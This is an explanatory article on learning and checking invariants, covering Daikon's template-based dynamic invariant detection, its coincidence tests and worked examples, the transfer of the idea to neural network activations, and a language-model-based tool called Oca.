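# Learning and Checking Invariants over Neural Network Activations

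## What an invariant is, in a program and in a neural network

An invariant is a property that holds at a certain point in a program every time execution reaches that point. Programmers often write invariants into their code as assertions, statements that stop the program if a condition turns out to be false. Here are two lines of computation followed by an assertion:

```
y = x * x
z = y + 1
assert z >= 1
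```

The assertion holds for any integer x. A square is never negative, so y is at least 0 and z is at least 1. Reasoning like this, from the program's text without running it, is called static analysis. When it succeeds, it yields a proved invariant, which holds for all inputs.

The other way to find invariants is to run the program and observe its variables. Suppose someone runs these lines with x equal to 2, 3 and 5. Then y is 4, 9 and 25, and z is 5, 10 and 26. Several relations hold in all three runs, including z = y + 1 and y > x. The first holds for every x, but the second fails when x is 1. The three runs alone are not enough to tell the two apart, so both are candidates for what the literature calls a likely invariant, which is a relation that held on every recorded run and passed the detection tool's other tests (mainly tests against coincidence), but that nobody has proved for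 all runs.

In *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (2001), Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues tested their invariant detector, Daikon, on a textbook program that sums an array B of length N and stores the result in S. They ran the program on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements and recorded the variables at several program points, such as a procedure's entry or exit. Each pass through a program point gives one sample, the tuple of values recorded there. At the exit, Daikon reported that S equals the sum of B, which is what the program is meant to compute. At the entry, it reported that N equals the size of B, which must hold for the program to work correctly but was missing from the textbook's formal specification. It also reported that N lies between 7 and 13. This last property came from the test suite, the set of inputs the researchers chose, and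 it disappeared when they drew the array lengths from a different distribution.

So a likely invariant can describe the program, the inputs, or a mixture of both, and the recorded values alone don't show which. A programmer can often tell by reading it, and sometimes a prover can. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) reports that in experiments with Java programs, a static checker could prove over 95% of the properties Daikon proposed. Both methods are much weaker for neural networks.

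### Layers, neurons and activations

A neural network is also a program, but it consists mostly of numbers that no programmer chose. A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers of small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A neuron is on if its activation is above zero and off otherwise, and a layer's activation pattern records which of its neurons are on. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

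*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) gives an example network small enough to work through by hand. The network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and assigns the pair to one of two classes. All its biases are zero.

- Layer 1: a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- Layer 2: b₁ = ReLU(0.5a₁ − 0.2a₂) and b₂ = ReLU(−0.5a₁ + 0.1a₂)
- Output: y₁ = b₁ − b₂ and y₂ = b₂ − b₁, and the larger score decides the class

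The input (1, −1) gives activations (2, 0) in layer 1 and (1, 0) in layer 2, and scores of 1 and −1. The network picks class 1.

This network has invariants that follow from its weights. For example, the network predicts class 1 whenever a₁ is on and a₂ is off. When a₂ is zero, b₁ is half of a₁, which is positive, and b₂ is the ReLU of a negative number, which is zero. So y₁ is positive and y₂ is negative. This proof covers every input with that pattern, including inputs that were not recorded.

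Suppose someone ignores the weights and records activations on the inputs (1, −1), (2, −3) and (1, −3). The values of a₁ are 2, 5 and 4, and those of b₁ are 1, 2.5 and 2. The relation b₁ = 0.5a₁ fits all three inputs. It is an instance of the template y = ax + b, where a template is a form of relation with blanks for the variables and constants. But on the input (3, 1), a₁ is 2 and b₁ is 0.2 rather than 1. The relation held on the recorded inputs because a₂ happened to be off on all of them. Like the array length of 7 to 13 elements, it reflects the choice of inputs.

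Language models have a different layout. Most are transformers, which cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to each of these vectors. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, define a layer as two such additions. Self-attention adds to the vector at each position a weighted sum of information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then adds the result of a computation on that position alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at one position as

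h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Δ_ℓ^MHA + Δ_ℓ^FFN

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and the two Δ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward network. The usual name for this running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

In a transformer, "activation" usually means one coordinate of such a vector. These coordinates can be negative, so "on" and "off" have a natural meaning only for feed-forward neurons that use ReLU or a similar function. Each layer also produces one vector for every token in a text, so an analyst has to decide which vectors to include in the sample.

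### The analogy, and where it strains

Ma, Liu and colleagues treat a network's activations quite literally like a program's variables in *NIC*, a 2019 method for catching adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered, often only slightly, so that the network misclassifies them). They show two pieces of code side by side. The first computes Fibonacci numbers, with one assertion that the argument is not negative and another that restricts which lines may call the function. The second is a network written as a loop over layers. Each pass ends with two assertions, one about the current layer's activations and one about how they relate to the previous layer's.

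| In a program | In a network |
|---|---|
| program point | layer |
| variable | activation |
| sample | activations recorded on one input |
| test suite | training inputs |
| path through the branches | activation pattern |
| assertion | check on activations at run time |

A ReLU is a branch that outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise returns the input unchanged. Gopinath and colleagues therefore compare an activation pattern to the list of branch conditions that picks out one path through a program. The comparison is close because two runs of a program that take the same branches execute the same statements, and, as *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) explains, all inputs that share a pattern across every ReLU neuron lie in one region where the network computes a single linear function.

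The mechanics carry over easily, but the values are harder to handle. Many program variables are integers or references, for which a relation either holds or does not, and Daikon drops a candidate at the first sample that breaks it. Fractional numbers need some tolerance even in software, so by default Daikon treats two of them as equal if their ratio differs from 1 by no more than 0.0001. In a network nearly everything is continuous, and a single activation may depend on hundreds of others. Ranges and on/off patterns still work as invariants, but few equations between activations are likely to hold within such a small tolerance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their invariants are approximate and describe them as probability distributions. In practice each one is a one-class model, which is fit only to normal examples and scores how well a new example matches them. The word "invariant"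 is therefore used more loosely here, and *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) calls each fitted model a "neural network invariant". No single sample can refute a distribution in the way that x = 1 refutes y > x. A sample can only be more or less improbable under the distribution, so someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as a violation.

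Neurons also lack declared meanings. A program variable has a name and a type, and Daikon can use type information to avoid comparing, say, a temperature with a count of seconds. A person who reads that N lies between 7 and 13 will immediately suspect that the range comes from the test suite. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) applies a rule-learning tool for networks to a classifier of handwritten digits. One of the tool's rules for the digit 5 includes the condition that neuron 0 of a certain layer is at most 888.6. A person reading that condition can't tell whether it holds for fives in general or only for the fives in the training set.

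There is also usually no specification to compare a network's invariant with. The array program came from a book that states formally what each program should do, so Ernst and colleagues could check Daikon's output against those statements. Networks learn from examples, often with no written requirements beyond the correct label for each one. The labels can show that an output was wrong, but not whether the network should satisfy a particular relation between two hidden layers. A proof could still establish that the relation holds, though not that it is desirable. Gopinath and colleagues warned in 2019 that a formal check typically takes a lot of computation, and they offered testing on fresh data as the substitute.

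Training inputs also differ from a test suite because the network's weights were fitted to them, whereas a programmer normally writes a program before testing it. Activations on training inputs may therefore be more regular than activations on new inputs of the same kind, and relations learned from the training inputs may look more reliable than they are.

### Kinds of data and kinds of error

For this reason, it matters which data a number comes from. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the training data are the scanned digits used to set its weights, and analysts commonly learn the relations from the same scans. Held-out data are other scans from the same collection, set aside for measuring error and not used to train the network or learn the relations. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source, such as photographs of house numbers. The difference between the inputs a relation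 was learned on and those it is checked on is called a distribution shift.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath et al.) reports three rules that were correct on every training image that met their conditions, but two of them sometimes failed on held-out images. A rule's support is the number of recorded inputs that satisfy its condition. On held-out images, the rule with a support of 4,332 was still correct every time, the rule with a support of 917 was correct 94.66% of the time, and the rule with a support of 54 was correct 80% of the time. This order is expected, but three rules are too few to establish a trend. The held-out images also came from the same source as the training images, so the figures don't show how the rules would perform under a real distribution shift.

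A check on activations can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the check flags an input the model handles correctly, such as a slanted 7 that the network classifies as a 7. A miss occurs when the check fails to flag an input the model handles wrongly, such as a 4 that the network classifies as a 9. Both can happen with the small network above. On (3, 1) the relation b₁ = 0.5a₁ breaks but the network still outputs class 1, so the check raises a false alarm if class 1 is correct. On (1, −2) the relation holds and the network again outputs class 1, so the check misses an error if the correct answer is class 2.

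Such a check directly measures how much a new input differs from the recorded ones, not whether the model's answer is wrong. Detectors tend to treat the two as the same. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) describes the NIC detector as flagging an input as adversarial whenever its joint one-class model places the input outside the training distribution. This inference is reasonable if most unfamiliar inputs are attacks, but much less so if many are harmless.

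Most checks give each input a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad inputs but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and random guessing gives 0.5. If two bad inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the bad input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Even when the AUROC is high, a threshold must still be chosen, and one that works well on held-out data may work poorly after the data distribution shifts.

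In machine learning, "invariance" usually means that something stays the same when the input is transformed, as when a classifier gives the same label to a photograph and to a rotated copy. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) measures this inside networks, by how much rotating, scaling or shifting an image changes the activations. Invariance in that sense compares runs on different versions of an input, whereas an invariant here is a relation among values within a single run. A network can have many such invariants but little invariance, or the reverse.

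### The steps of the task

Carrying the software method over to a network involves six steps.

1. Record: run the network on ordinary inputs and store the activations at chosen layers.
2. Propose: list candidate relations, from simple ranges and on/off patterns to fitted distributions.
3. Test: discard the candidates that the recordings contradict or that coincidence could explain, and measure the rest on held-out data.
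4. Set a threshold: decide how far an activation may stray from a relation before the check fires, given the rate of false alarms that users will put up with.
5. Check: evaluate the surviving relations on each new input while the network is in use.
6. Test again on unfamiliar inputs: measure false alarms and misses on data from other sources, where the relations may have stopped holding for reasons that have nothing to do with errors.

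## How to detect likely invariants in a running program

Daikon finds likely invariants by generating every relation its templates can express and checking each one against values recorded from a running program. A tool adds code to the program so that it writes out its variables while running on a test suite. Daikon drops a relation as soon as one sample contradicts it, then reports the remaining relations, except those that could be coincidences and those that follow from others on the list.

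### Recording the samples

Programmers call the added code instrumentation. For C programs, the tool that Ernst and colleagues described in 2001 reads the source code, works out which variables each procedure can use at its entry and exit, and inserts statements at those points to write the variables' values to a trace file. The instrumented program compiles and runs like the original, but writing the trace can make it more than ten times slower. At an exit, the trace also includes the return value and the values that variables had at entry. The entry values are needed for relations that describe what a procedure changes. Daikon writes the entry value of x as orig(x).

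The same paper gives a small example, a C procedure that adds y to the number stored at address x and returns the result:

```
int inc(int *x, int y) {
  *x += y;
  return *x;
}
```

Here are four of the samples from its exit, without the memory addresses:

| `orig(*x)` | `y` | `*x` | return value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

In every recorded call, the return value equals `*x`, y is 1, and `*x` is `orig(*x)` + 1. Reading the code shows that only the first property holds in general. The other two hold here because every call passed 1 for y.

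Daikon's inference engine accepts only two kinds of data: single numbers (including characters and true/false values) and sequences of numbers. The instrumentation converts everything else into these forms, for example by turning an array of tree nodes into one array of left children and another of right children. The engine therefore doesn't depend on the programming language, and by 2007 Ernst and colleagues had also used it on spreadsheets. A table of activations would also be a valid input.

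### Generating and discarding candidates

In *Efficient Incremental Algorithms for Dynamic Detection of Likely Invariants*, Perkins and Ernst illustrate the basic algorithm with two templates, "is odd" and "equals", and three variables, x, y and z. Applying the templates to the variables gives six candidates: odd(x), odd(y), odd(z), x = y, x = z and y = z. The algorithm starts by assuming all six are true. The sample (3, 4, 3) eliminates odd(y), x = y and y = z. If the next sample is (5, 2, 8), it eliminates odd(z) and x = z, leaving only odd(x). The algorithm never restores an eliminated candidate, so it can discard each sample after using it.

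A template with a constant, such as x ≥ c, has a version for every possible c, so Daikon keeps a single candidate for all of them and fits c to the data. If the smallest value so far is 42, the candidate is x ≥ 42, and when a 10 arrives it becomes x ≥ 10. A value that doesn't fit therefore widens the range, whereas it would rule out an equation. Any set of numbers has a smallest and a largest value, so Daikon relies mainly on the coincidence test to keep meaningless ranges out of its output.

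For y = ax + b, two samples with different values of x determine a and b, and checking each later sample takes little arithmetic. For z = ax + by + c, three suitable samples determine a, b and c. In the modulus template, x always leaves the same remainder when divided by some number. Daikon finds that number by taking the greatest common divisor of the differences between the values of x. If x has been 7, 13 and 25, the differences are 6, 12 and 18, so x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6. If the next value is 28, the invariant weakens to remainder 1 when divided by 3.

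### The template library

The 2001 version of Daikon had these templates, where a, b and c are constants that it computes from the samples:

| Variables | Templates |
|---|---|
| One variable of any kind | constant (x = a); never set; one of a few values (x ∈ {a, b, c}) |
| One number | range (a ≤ x ≤ b, or only one of the limits); nonzero (x ≠ 0); modulus (x ≡ a mod b); nonmodulus (x mod b takes every value except a) |
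| Two numbers | linear relation (y = ax + b); ordering (<, ≤, >, ≥, =, ≠); function of one variable, such as y = \|x\| or y = −x; any one-number template applied to x + y or x − y |
| Three numbers | linear relation (z = ax + by + c); function of two variables, such as z = max(x, y) or z = xy |
| One sequence | smallest and largest sequence in dictionary order; elements in rising or falling order, or all equal; a relation that every element satisfies |
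| Two sequences | linear relation between matching elements; ordering in dictionary order; one is part of the other; one is the reverse of the other |
| A sequence and a number | the number is an element of the sequence |

Daikon tries every one-variable template on each variable, every two-variable template on each pair and every three-variable template on each triple. It treats each program point separately.

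Ernst and colleagues chose the list by judgment rather than from theory. They began with relations that seemed natural from their own programming experience, then added and removed some as they analysed more programs. They made these changes only between experiments, to avoid tuning the tool to a particular program. Users can add their own templates, and by 2007 the library had grown to 75.

By 2007, Daikon could also report conditional relations. A paper from that year by Ernst and colleagues gives the example of a stack (a list where items are added and removed only at the top) stored in a fixed-size array. Daikon reported that the procedure for checking whether the stack is full returns true exactly when the index of the top item equals the array's length minus 1. To find such relations, Daikon needs a condition to start from. It has a few built in, such as whether a procedure returned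 true or false, and can read others from a file.

Daikon cannot find a relation outside its library of templates, however well the data support it. Its linear relations cover at most three variables, and z = x² + y fits none of the templates above. *DIG*, a paper on a tool for finding polynomial relations, explains that adding templates is not a practical remedy because every polynomial degree and every number of variables would need its own template. The three-variable limit matters for neural networks because even a very small neuron may add up more than three inputs.

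### Derived variables

Programmers often care about quantities that no variable holds, such as the length of an array or its last element. Daikon adds these as derived variables and treats them like any others. From a sequence s, it derives the length, the first two elements and the last two elements. If s contains numbers, it also derives their sum, minimum and maximum. From a sequence s and a number i, it derives the elements s[i] and s[i−1] and the parts of s that end at those positions. It includes both positions because a programmer may store either the last valid index or the first invalid one. Daikon also counts how often the program has called each procedure.

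Derived variables let a small library of templates express many more relations. Daikon has no template for "i is a valid index of A", but once size(A) is a variable, the ordinary ordering template yields i < size(A). But the number of variables grows quickly. In replace, a C program that Ernst and colleagues used for many of their measurements, an average program point had 6 original variables and 65 derived ones.

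Daikon therefore adds derived variables in stages and uses the invariants it has already found to avoid creating pointless variables. For example, if j is always at least size(A), it doesn't create A[j], which would lie outside the array. It also stops after a fixed number of rounds, since it could otherwise derive variables from derived variables forever.

### The array-sum program, step by step

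The program that sums an array comes from *The Science of Programming*, a textbook by David Gries. With the capital letters that Daikon's output uses for the variables, it amounts to this:

```
S = 0
I = 0
while I < N:
    S = S + B[I]
    I = I + 1
```

Besides the entry and exit, Daikon recorded the variables at the loop head, the point that execution reaches before each pass through the loop and once more when the loop ends. For the array [3, −1, 4], the loop head would give four samples:

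| I | S | sum of the first I elements of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

The last column is a derived variable, sum(B[0..I−1]), and it equals S in every row. This equality holds for every array, and it is the reason the program works. When the loop ends, I equals N, so the first I elements are the whole array and S = sum(B). Other candidates, including S ≥ I, also hold in these four samples. If a later array starts with −5, a sample at the loop head will have I = 1 and S = −5, which rules out S ≥ I.

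With the first test suite, the output contained the relations from Gries's specification and N = size(B). It also contained the accidental relation N in [7..13] and irrelevant ones, such as N never being equal to the last element of B.

Ernst, Czeisler and colleagues, in *Quickly Detecting Relevant Program Invariants*, ran the program again in 2000 on 100 arrays drawn from an exponential distribution, with lengths from 0 to 35. The output was much shorter:

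| Program point | Reported relations |
|---|---|
| Entry | N = size(B); N ≥ 0 |
| Loop head | N = size(B); S = sum(B[0..I−1]); N ≥ 0; I ≥ 0; I ≤ N |
| Exit | B unchanged; N = I = orig(N) = size(B); S = sum(B); N ≥ 0 |

With the more varied test suite, N ≥ 0, which Gries did state, has replaced N in [7..13]. But N = size(B) also depends on the inputs. As Ernst and colleagues point out, the same code could sum only the first part of an array, with N smaller than the array's length. If the test suite had included such calls, N = size(B) would have disappeared too. It survived because the researchers wrote tests that matched how Gries meant the program to be used.

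Daikon found every condition that Gries stated formally in two chapters of the book. The researchers call this only a good initial test, since they built the test suites themselves and the programs are tiny.

### Why the survivors determine the cost

Ernst and colleagues summarise the running time informally as

time ≈ (V³ × F + R × L) × P

where V is the number of variables at a program point, F the time it takes to falsify a typical candidate, R the number of relations that are never falsified, L the size of the test suite, and P the number of program points. The first term covers the false candidates. There are many of them, because the number of triples grows with the cube of the number of variables, but most fail within the first few samples. The second term covers the survivors, which Daikon has to check against every sample.

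In the replace program, 71 variables give 57,155 possible triples, and 1,000 test runs produced an average of 10,120 samples per program point. If each triple has one candidate invariant that fails on the third sample, rejecting them all takes about 171,000 checks. A candidate that survives must be checked against all 10,120 samples, so 17 survivors take about as many checks as all the failures together.

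Daikon took 220 seconds for an average program point with 1,000 test runs and 540 seconds with 3,000, on a 450 MHz computer. The paper's trend line shows time growing more slowly with the number of variables than the roughly quadratic growth the paper describes. Doubling the variables multiplied the time by about 2.5, and five times as many variables multiplied it by about 8, whereas quadratic growth would give 4 and 25.

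So the true relations are the ones worth eliminating in advance. Many of them are also useless to a reader because they restate something already on the list.

### Equal variables and implied relations

If two variables are equal in every sample, any relation that holds for one also holds for the other. Daikon therefore picks one variable from each group of equal variables and ignores the rest. At the exit of the array-sum program, N, I, orig(N) and size(B) are all equal, so Daikon compares only one of them with S.

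More generally, Daikon skips relations that others imply. If x lies between 7 and 13, Daikon need not report that x is nonzero. If y = x and x ≥ z, it need not check whether y is the maximum of x and z. A general theorem prover would be too slow, so Daikon uses hand-written rules for specific implications. If a rule is missing, the output may include a redundant relation.

Ernst and colleagues counted what happened to the candidates for tcas, a 136-line aircraft collision-avoidance program that software researchers often use for experiments:

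| Outcome | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Contradicted by a sample | 5,473,523 |
| Never contradicted, but possibly a coincidence | 10,694 |
| Implied by another surviving relation | 9,985 |
| Reported | 3,008 |
| Total checked | 5,497,210 |

The samples eliminated 99.6% of the candidates. Daikon reported 3,008 of the remaining 23,687, or about one in eight. That is still more than 20 relations for every line of the program, far more than most people would want to read.

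The total excludes 1,686,543 candidates that Daikon never checked because it had already determined the result. Nearly all of these, 1,677,618, were true but redundant. Without the rules for implied relations, Daikon would have tested them against every sample, and there would have been about 70 times as many surviving candidates. The researchers could not measure how much time the rules saved, because without them Daikon ran out of memory.

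Daikon can also report relations that are true and new but useless. On replace, it reported that a true/false variable was always less than the first character of a pattern. To prevent this, the researchers used a tool that analyzes the source code to find which variables interact, for example because the program adds or compares them. On three test programs, this cut the average number of variables that Daikon would compare with a given variable from 10.3 to 1.2. It nearly halved the number of reported relations, and the ones the researchers saw disappear looked irrelevant. The method relies on source code that keeps unrelated quantities apart. It would rule out very little in a network layer, where each neuron usually takes input from all the neurons of the previous layer.

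Skipping implied relations is harder when Daikon reads each sample only once, because an equality that has held so far may fail later. Perkins and Ernst solved this by letting Daikon restore the skipped relations when an equality fails. Daikon starts with all comparable variables in one group, treats them as equal, and splits the group when a sample gives them different values. Suppose x and z have both been 4, then 6, then 8, and Daikon has kept only "x is even". The next sample has x = 2 and z = 5. Daikon now copies the relation to z, giving "z is even". The copy is correct for the earlier samples, because z equaled x in all of them, but z = 5 immediately eliminates it.

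They tested this on flex, a widely used C program with an average of 275 variables per program point. The basic algorithm would have created more than 750 million candidates, and it ran out of memory even on small portions of the program. The improved version processed the full trace. It took almost 18 times as long without the grouping of equal variables.

### Debugging with a surprising relation

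Ernst and colleagues also tested whether the output helps programmers. They gave it to two programmers working together on replace, an uncommented 563-line C program that searches text for a pattern and substitutes another string. Its patterns could contain `*`, meaning zero or more repetitions, and the task was to add `+`, meaning one or more. The relations came from running 100 tests picked at random from the 5,542 supplied with the program.

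The programmers planned to copy and adapt `stclose`, the procedure that handles `*`. It edits the compiled pattern, which the program keeps in a 100-element array. The programmers believed that the procedure's main loop ran on every call, which requires the variable `lastj` to be less than `*j`, the position where the next character goes. But Daikon reported `lastj` ≤ `*j` at the procedure's entry, which allows the two to be equal.

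The programmers used Daikon's search tool to look through the recorded samples for calls in which the two variables were equal. They found several, and in all of them `*j` was at least 101, beyond the end of the array. Some patterns were too long once compiled, and the program overran the array without reporting an error. Apparently nobody had noticed this before, despite the thousands of tests.

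The programmers recognized the error because they expected a stricter relation than the one Daikon reported. The faulty runs were among those recorded, so Daikon had learned `lastj` ≤ `*j`, which permits the fault. An assertion of that relation would not have failed on those runs. The same problem arises for any detector that learns from recordings containing undetected errors. It is worse in a neural network, where nobody knows what relation to expect between two neurons.

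Daikon also reported that the program called two procedures equally often, which showed that one branch of the code had never run in the 100 tests. After the change, its output showed that the programmers' new procedure advanced `*j` by at least 2 where the old one advanced it by 1, as they had intended. This evidence is anecdotal because it comes from one pair of programmers, with no comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that the programmers could have learned all of this from careful reading and ordinary debugging tools.

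A hundred runs is also a small sample. When the researchers varied the number of tests for replace, the reported relations changed most between 500 and 1,000 runs. Only 2.5% of the two-variable relations differed between the 2,000-run and 2,500-run results. The inputs mattered too. Purely random inputs rarely formed a valid pattern, so the procedures that process patterns hardly ever ran, and Daikon missed many of the relations it had found with the hand-made tests.

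### Letting a language model propose the candidates

*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaces the template library with a language model. Its tool, Oca, works on Java programs. For each entry and exit of a method (Java's term for a procedure), Oca gives the model the source code, documentation and other information about the surrounding class, and asks for up to five conditions that should hold there. It discards conditions that are malformed or trivially true, inserts the rest into the program and runs the project's existing tests. It reports a condition if the tests evaluated it at least once and it never failed.

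One example is a method from Spring, a popular Java framework, that converts a collection into another type of object. Oca reported that if the source type can already serve as the target type, the method returns the source unchanged. Daikon reported only that the method does not change one internal field. Daikon could not have found Oca's relation, because checking it requires calling another method of the project, `isAssignableTo`. In 11 projects, an average of 28% of Oca's relations called a project-specific method, and 5% involved more than three variables.

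Unlike Daikon's simple formulas, a condition that calls a method may change the program's state, trigger the checks inside that method, or never finish. If a test that used to pass now fails, Oca searches for the conditions responsible and disables them. It also allows only one check at a time in each thread and stops runs that hang. Oca misses side effects that don't make a test fail.

To compare accuracy, the researchers took 50 relations from each tool, rewrote Daikon's as Java expressions and removed the tools' names. Two of the researchers then judged whether each relation followed from the code and the programmer's intent or only happened to hold in the tests. They classified 9 of Oca's 50 as false positives (18%) and 38 of Daikon's (76%). They agreed on 89 of the 100, and the third author settled the rest. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the sample covers only 19 methods,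 and the blinding may have been imperfect, since a reviewer can guess that a relation calling a project-specific method didn't come from Daikon.

The figure for Daikon is very different from the result of the earlier experiments, in which a static checker could prove over 95% of Daikon's proposals. The two studies used different programs and tests, so neither figure is a fixed property of Daikon. A rate also doesn't measure how many valid relations each tool found. On the six projects behind the sample, Daikon reported 498,100 relations and Oca 20,518. Daikon may well have found more valid relations in total, along with many more invalid ones.

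Oca achieved the lower rate even though it has no coincidence test and can accept a condition after a single evaluation. This suggests that much of its accuracy comes from the proposals, which draw on the names, comments and logic in the source code. A language model would find nothing comparable in a network's weights.

Arvan and colleagues also tested whether the relations could expose real bugs. They took 25 known bugs from five Java projects and inferred relations from the buggy version, leaving out the tests that reveal the bug. They then ran those tests and counted a bug as exposed if the tests broke a relation that held throughout the fixed version. Oca exposed 9 bugs and Daikon 4. Most of the difference comes from one project, Collections, where Oca exposed all five bugs and Daikon exposed one. In the other four projects combined, Oca exposed 4 and Daikon 3. The researchers don't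 discuss whether the language model was trained on these public projects, including the bug fixes.

Oca also took less time overall and used less disk space. Across the 11 projects it took 566 minutes and 27 GB, while Daikon took 2,817 minutes and 827 GB. Oca used less disk space mainly because it checks its conditions while the program runs and doesn't have to store traces. The model's services cost about $55. Daikon spent more than half of its time on one project, Netty, and was faster than Oca on four of the others. For three projects the researchers had to give Daikon an incomplete trace because the full one was too large or crashed it, which may also have changed the relations it reported.

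The study used only one language model, the fairly small gpt-4.1-mini, and a stronger one might do better. The researchers chose their prompt by counting how many of the resulting conditions survived the tests, so a trivial condition counted as much as an informative one. They made this choice using six of the projects they later used for the comparison, including every project in the false-positive sample but none of the five in the bug experiment.

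## How the detector decides that a relation is not a coincidence

A relation can hold in every sample just because there are few samples. If a procedure runs three times and x differs from y each time, that is poor evidence that x ≠ y always holds. A larger test suite would eliminate many such coincidences, but good test suites are hard to build. Ernst and colleagues therefore also gave Daikon a statistical test for the relations that no sample contradicts.

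The test's null hypothesis is that the values are random and the relation holds by luck. Daikon assumes a distribution for the values and computes the chance that random values would satisfy the relation in every sample. It reports the relation only if that chance is below the probability limit, which the 2001 paper sets at 0.01. In Ernst and colleagues' counts for the Gries programs and three C programs, the test withheld between 45% and 73% of the relations that held in every sample.

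### The chance of never seeing a zero

Take the relation x ≠ 0. Suppose the recorded values of x run from −100 to 99, a range of r = 200 integers that includes 0, but 0 itself never occurs. If every integer in the range is equally likely, a single sample is 0 with probability 1/r and something else with probability 1 − 1/r. If the samples are also independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that s samples contain no zero is

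(1 − 1/r)^s

With r = 200 and s = 100, this probability is 0.995^100, or about 0.61. A variable that can be 0 would, more often than not, have no zeros in 100 samples, so Daikon does not report that the variable is nonzero. The probability first falls below 0.01 at 919 samples.

The number of samples required is roughly 4.6 times the size of the range:

| Integers in the range | Samples needed to report x ≠ 0 |
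|---|---|
| 10 | 44 |
| 200 | 919 |
| 10,000 | 46,050 |

The test for x ≠ y works the same way. Two variables that each take r equally likely values are equal with probability 1/r. If x and y both lie between 1 and 9, the chance that they differ in all three of three samples is 0.70, and Daikon needs 40 samples before it can report the relation.

### Where a range really ends

Any set of numbers fits within some range, so Daikon checks how often the values near each end occur and reports a limit if it finds either of two patterns.

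The rule reports a limit when the observed values fit either of two patterns. In the first, the values stop abruptly. For example, if 100 arrays have random lengths from 7 to 13, each length occurs about 14 times. If 7, 8 and 9 each occur about that often and 6 never does, 7 looks like a real lower limit. In the second pattern, the extreme value occurs much more often than expected, as if the program had replaced everything beyond it with that value. A ReLU does this by replacing negative numbers with 0. For a neuron that is often off, the rule would probably report, correctly, that its activation is at least 0. If larger activations become gradually rarer up to the maximum, the rule would report no upper limit.

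The invariants Daikon infers can vary from one test suite to the next. The array elements in the first suite were random integers from −100 to 100, but Daikon inferred only the lower limit. It inferred both limits from a second suite of 100 arrays generated the same way, and it always did so with larger suites.

### Counting the same value many times

The formulas treat each sample as new evidence, but a program often passes the same point many times without changing a variable. The array-sum program reaches its loop head once more than the array has elements, so 100 arrays with an average length of 10 give about 1,100 samples there. Suppose none of the 100 arrays happens to start with 0. At the procedure's entry, Daikon has 100 samples and computes a 0.61 probability that 0 would be absent by chance, so it reports nothing. At the loop head, the same formula gives 0.004 because it counts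 repeated samples of the same 100 first elements as new evidence, and Daikon would report that the first element is never 0.

Ernst and colleagues saw this in their 2000 experiment with exponentially distributed arrays. When Daikon counted every sample, it reported at the loop head that all elements of B lay between −6,005 and 7,680. It reported no such range at the entry, although the program never changes B.

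The detector counts a variable's sample at a program point only if the program has assigned the variable since the last visit to that point. The instrumentation keeps a flag for each variable at each program point. Assigning a variable sets all its flags, and visiting a program point clears the flags there. An array assigned before a loop therefore counts once at the loop head, however many times the loop runs.

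The researchers compared this assignment rule with four alternatives on the three C programs. They judged by hand whether each relation that differed would help a programmer understand the code:

| Alternative rule | Relations added (relevant / irrelevant) | Relations lost (relevant / irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| Count every sample | 0 / 33 | 6 / 4 |
| Count only changed values | 4 / 19 | 1 / 8 |
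| Count changed values, and half of the rest at random | 0 / 36 | 6 / 8 |
| Count changed values, and enough of the rest to match the assignment rule's total | 0 / 26 | 6 / 8 |

Every alternative added more irrelevant relations than it removed. The changed-value rule came closest, and it is easier to implement because it needs no record of assignments. However, it ignores cases where the program recomputes a variable and gets the same value, which may be real evidence.

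With 1,000 test cases per program, there were only 165 of these differences, compared with about 5,000 reported relations. With 300 test cases there were 553, so the choice of rule matters more when data are scarce.

The assignment rule can also overcount evidence. Each procedure call assigns the parameters again, so a hundred calls with identical arguments count as a hundred pieces of evidence. This overcounting produced some unwanted relations in C programs, and the researchers corrected it in the version for Java.

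### Testing millions of candidates

A limit of 0.01 is lenient for a tool that checks millions of candidates. If a million candidates each have a 1% chance of passing by accident, the tool will report about 10,000 of them to the user. Ernst and colleagues used 0.01 in the 2001 paper partly to show what spurious relations look like, and they recommended a much smaller limit for real work.

The limit is only an upper bound on the rate of accidents, and the actual rate depends on the number of samples. If a million unrelated variables were each uniform over 200 values including 0, about 610,000 of them would never be 0 in 100 samples, but Daikon would report none because the computed chance of this happening is above the limit. With 919 samples, about 10,000 would never be 0, and Daikon would report them all. With 2,000 samples, the number falls to about 44. Daikon therefore reports the most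 accidental relations when there are just enough samples to pass the test.

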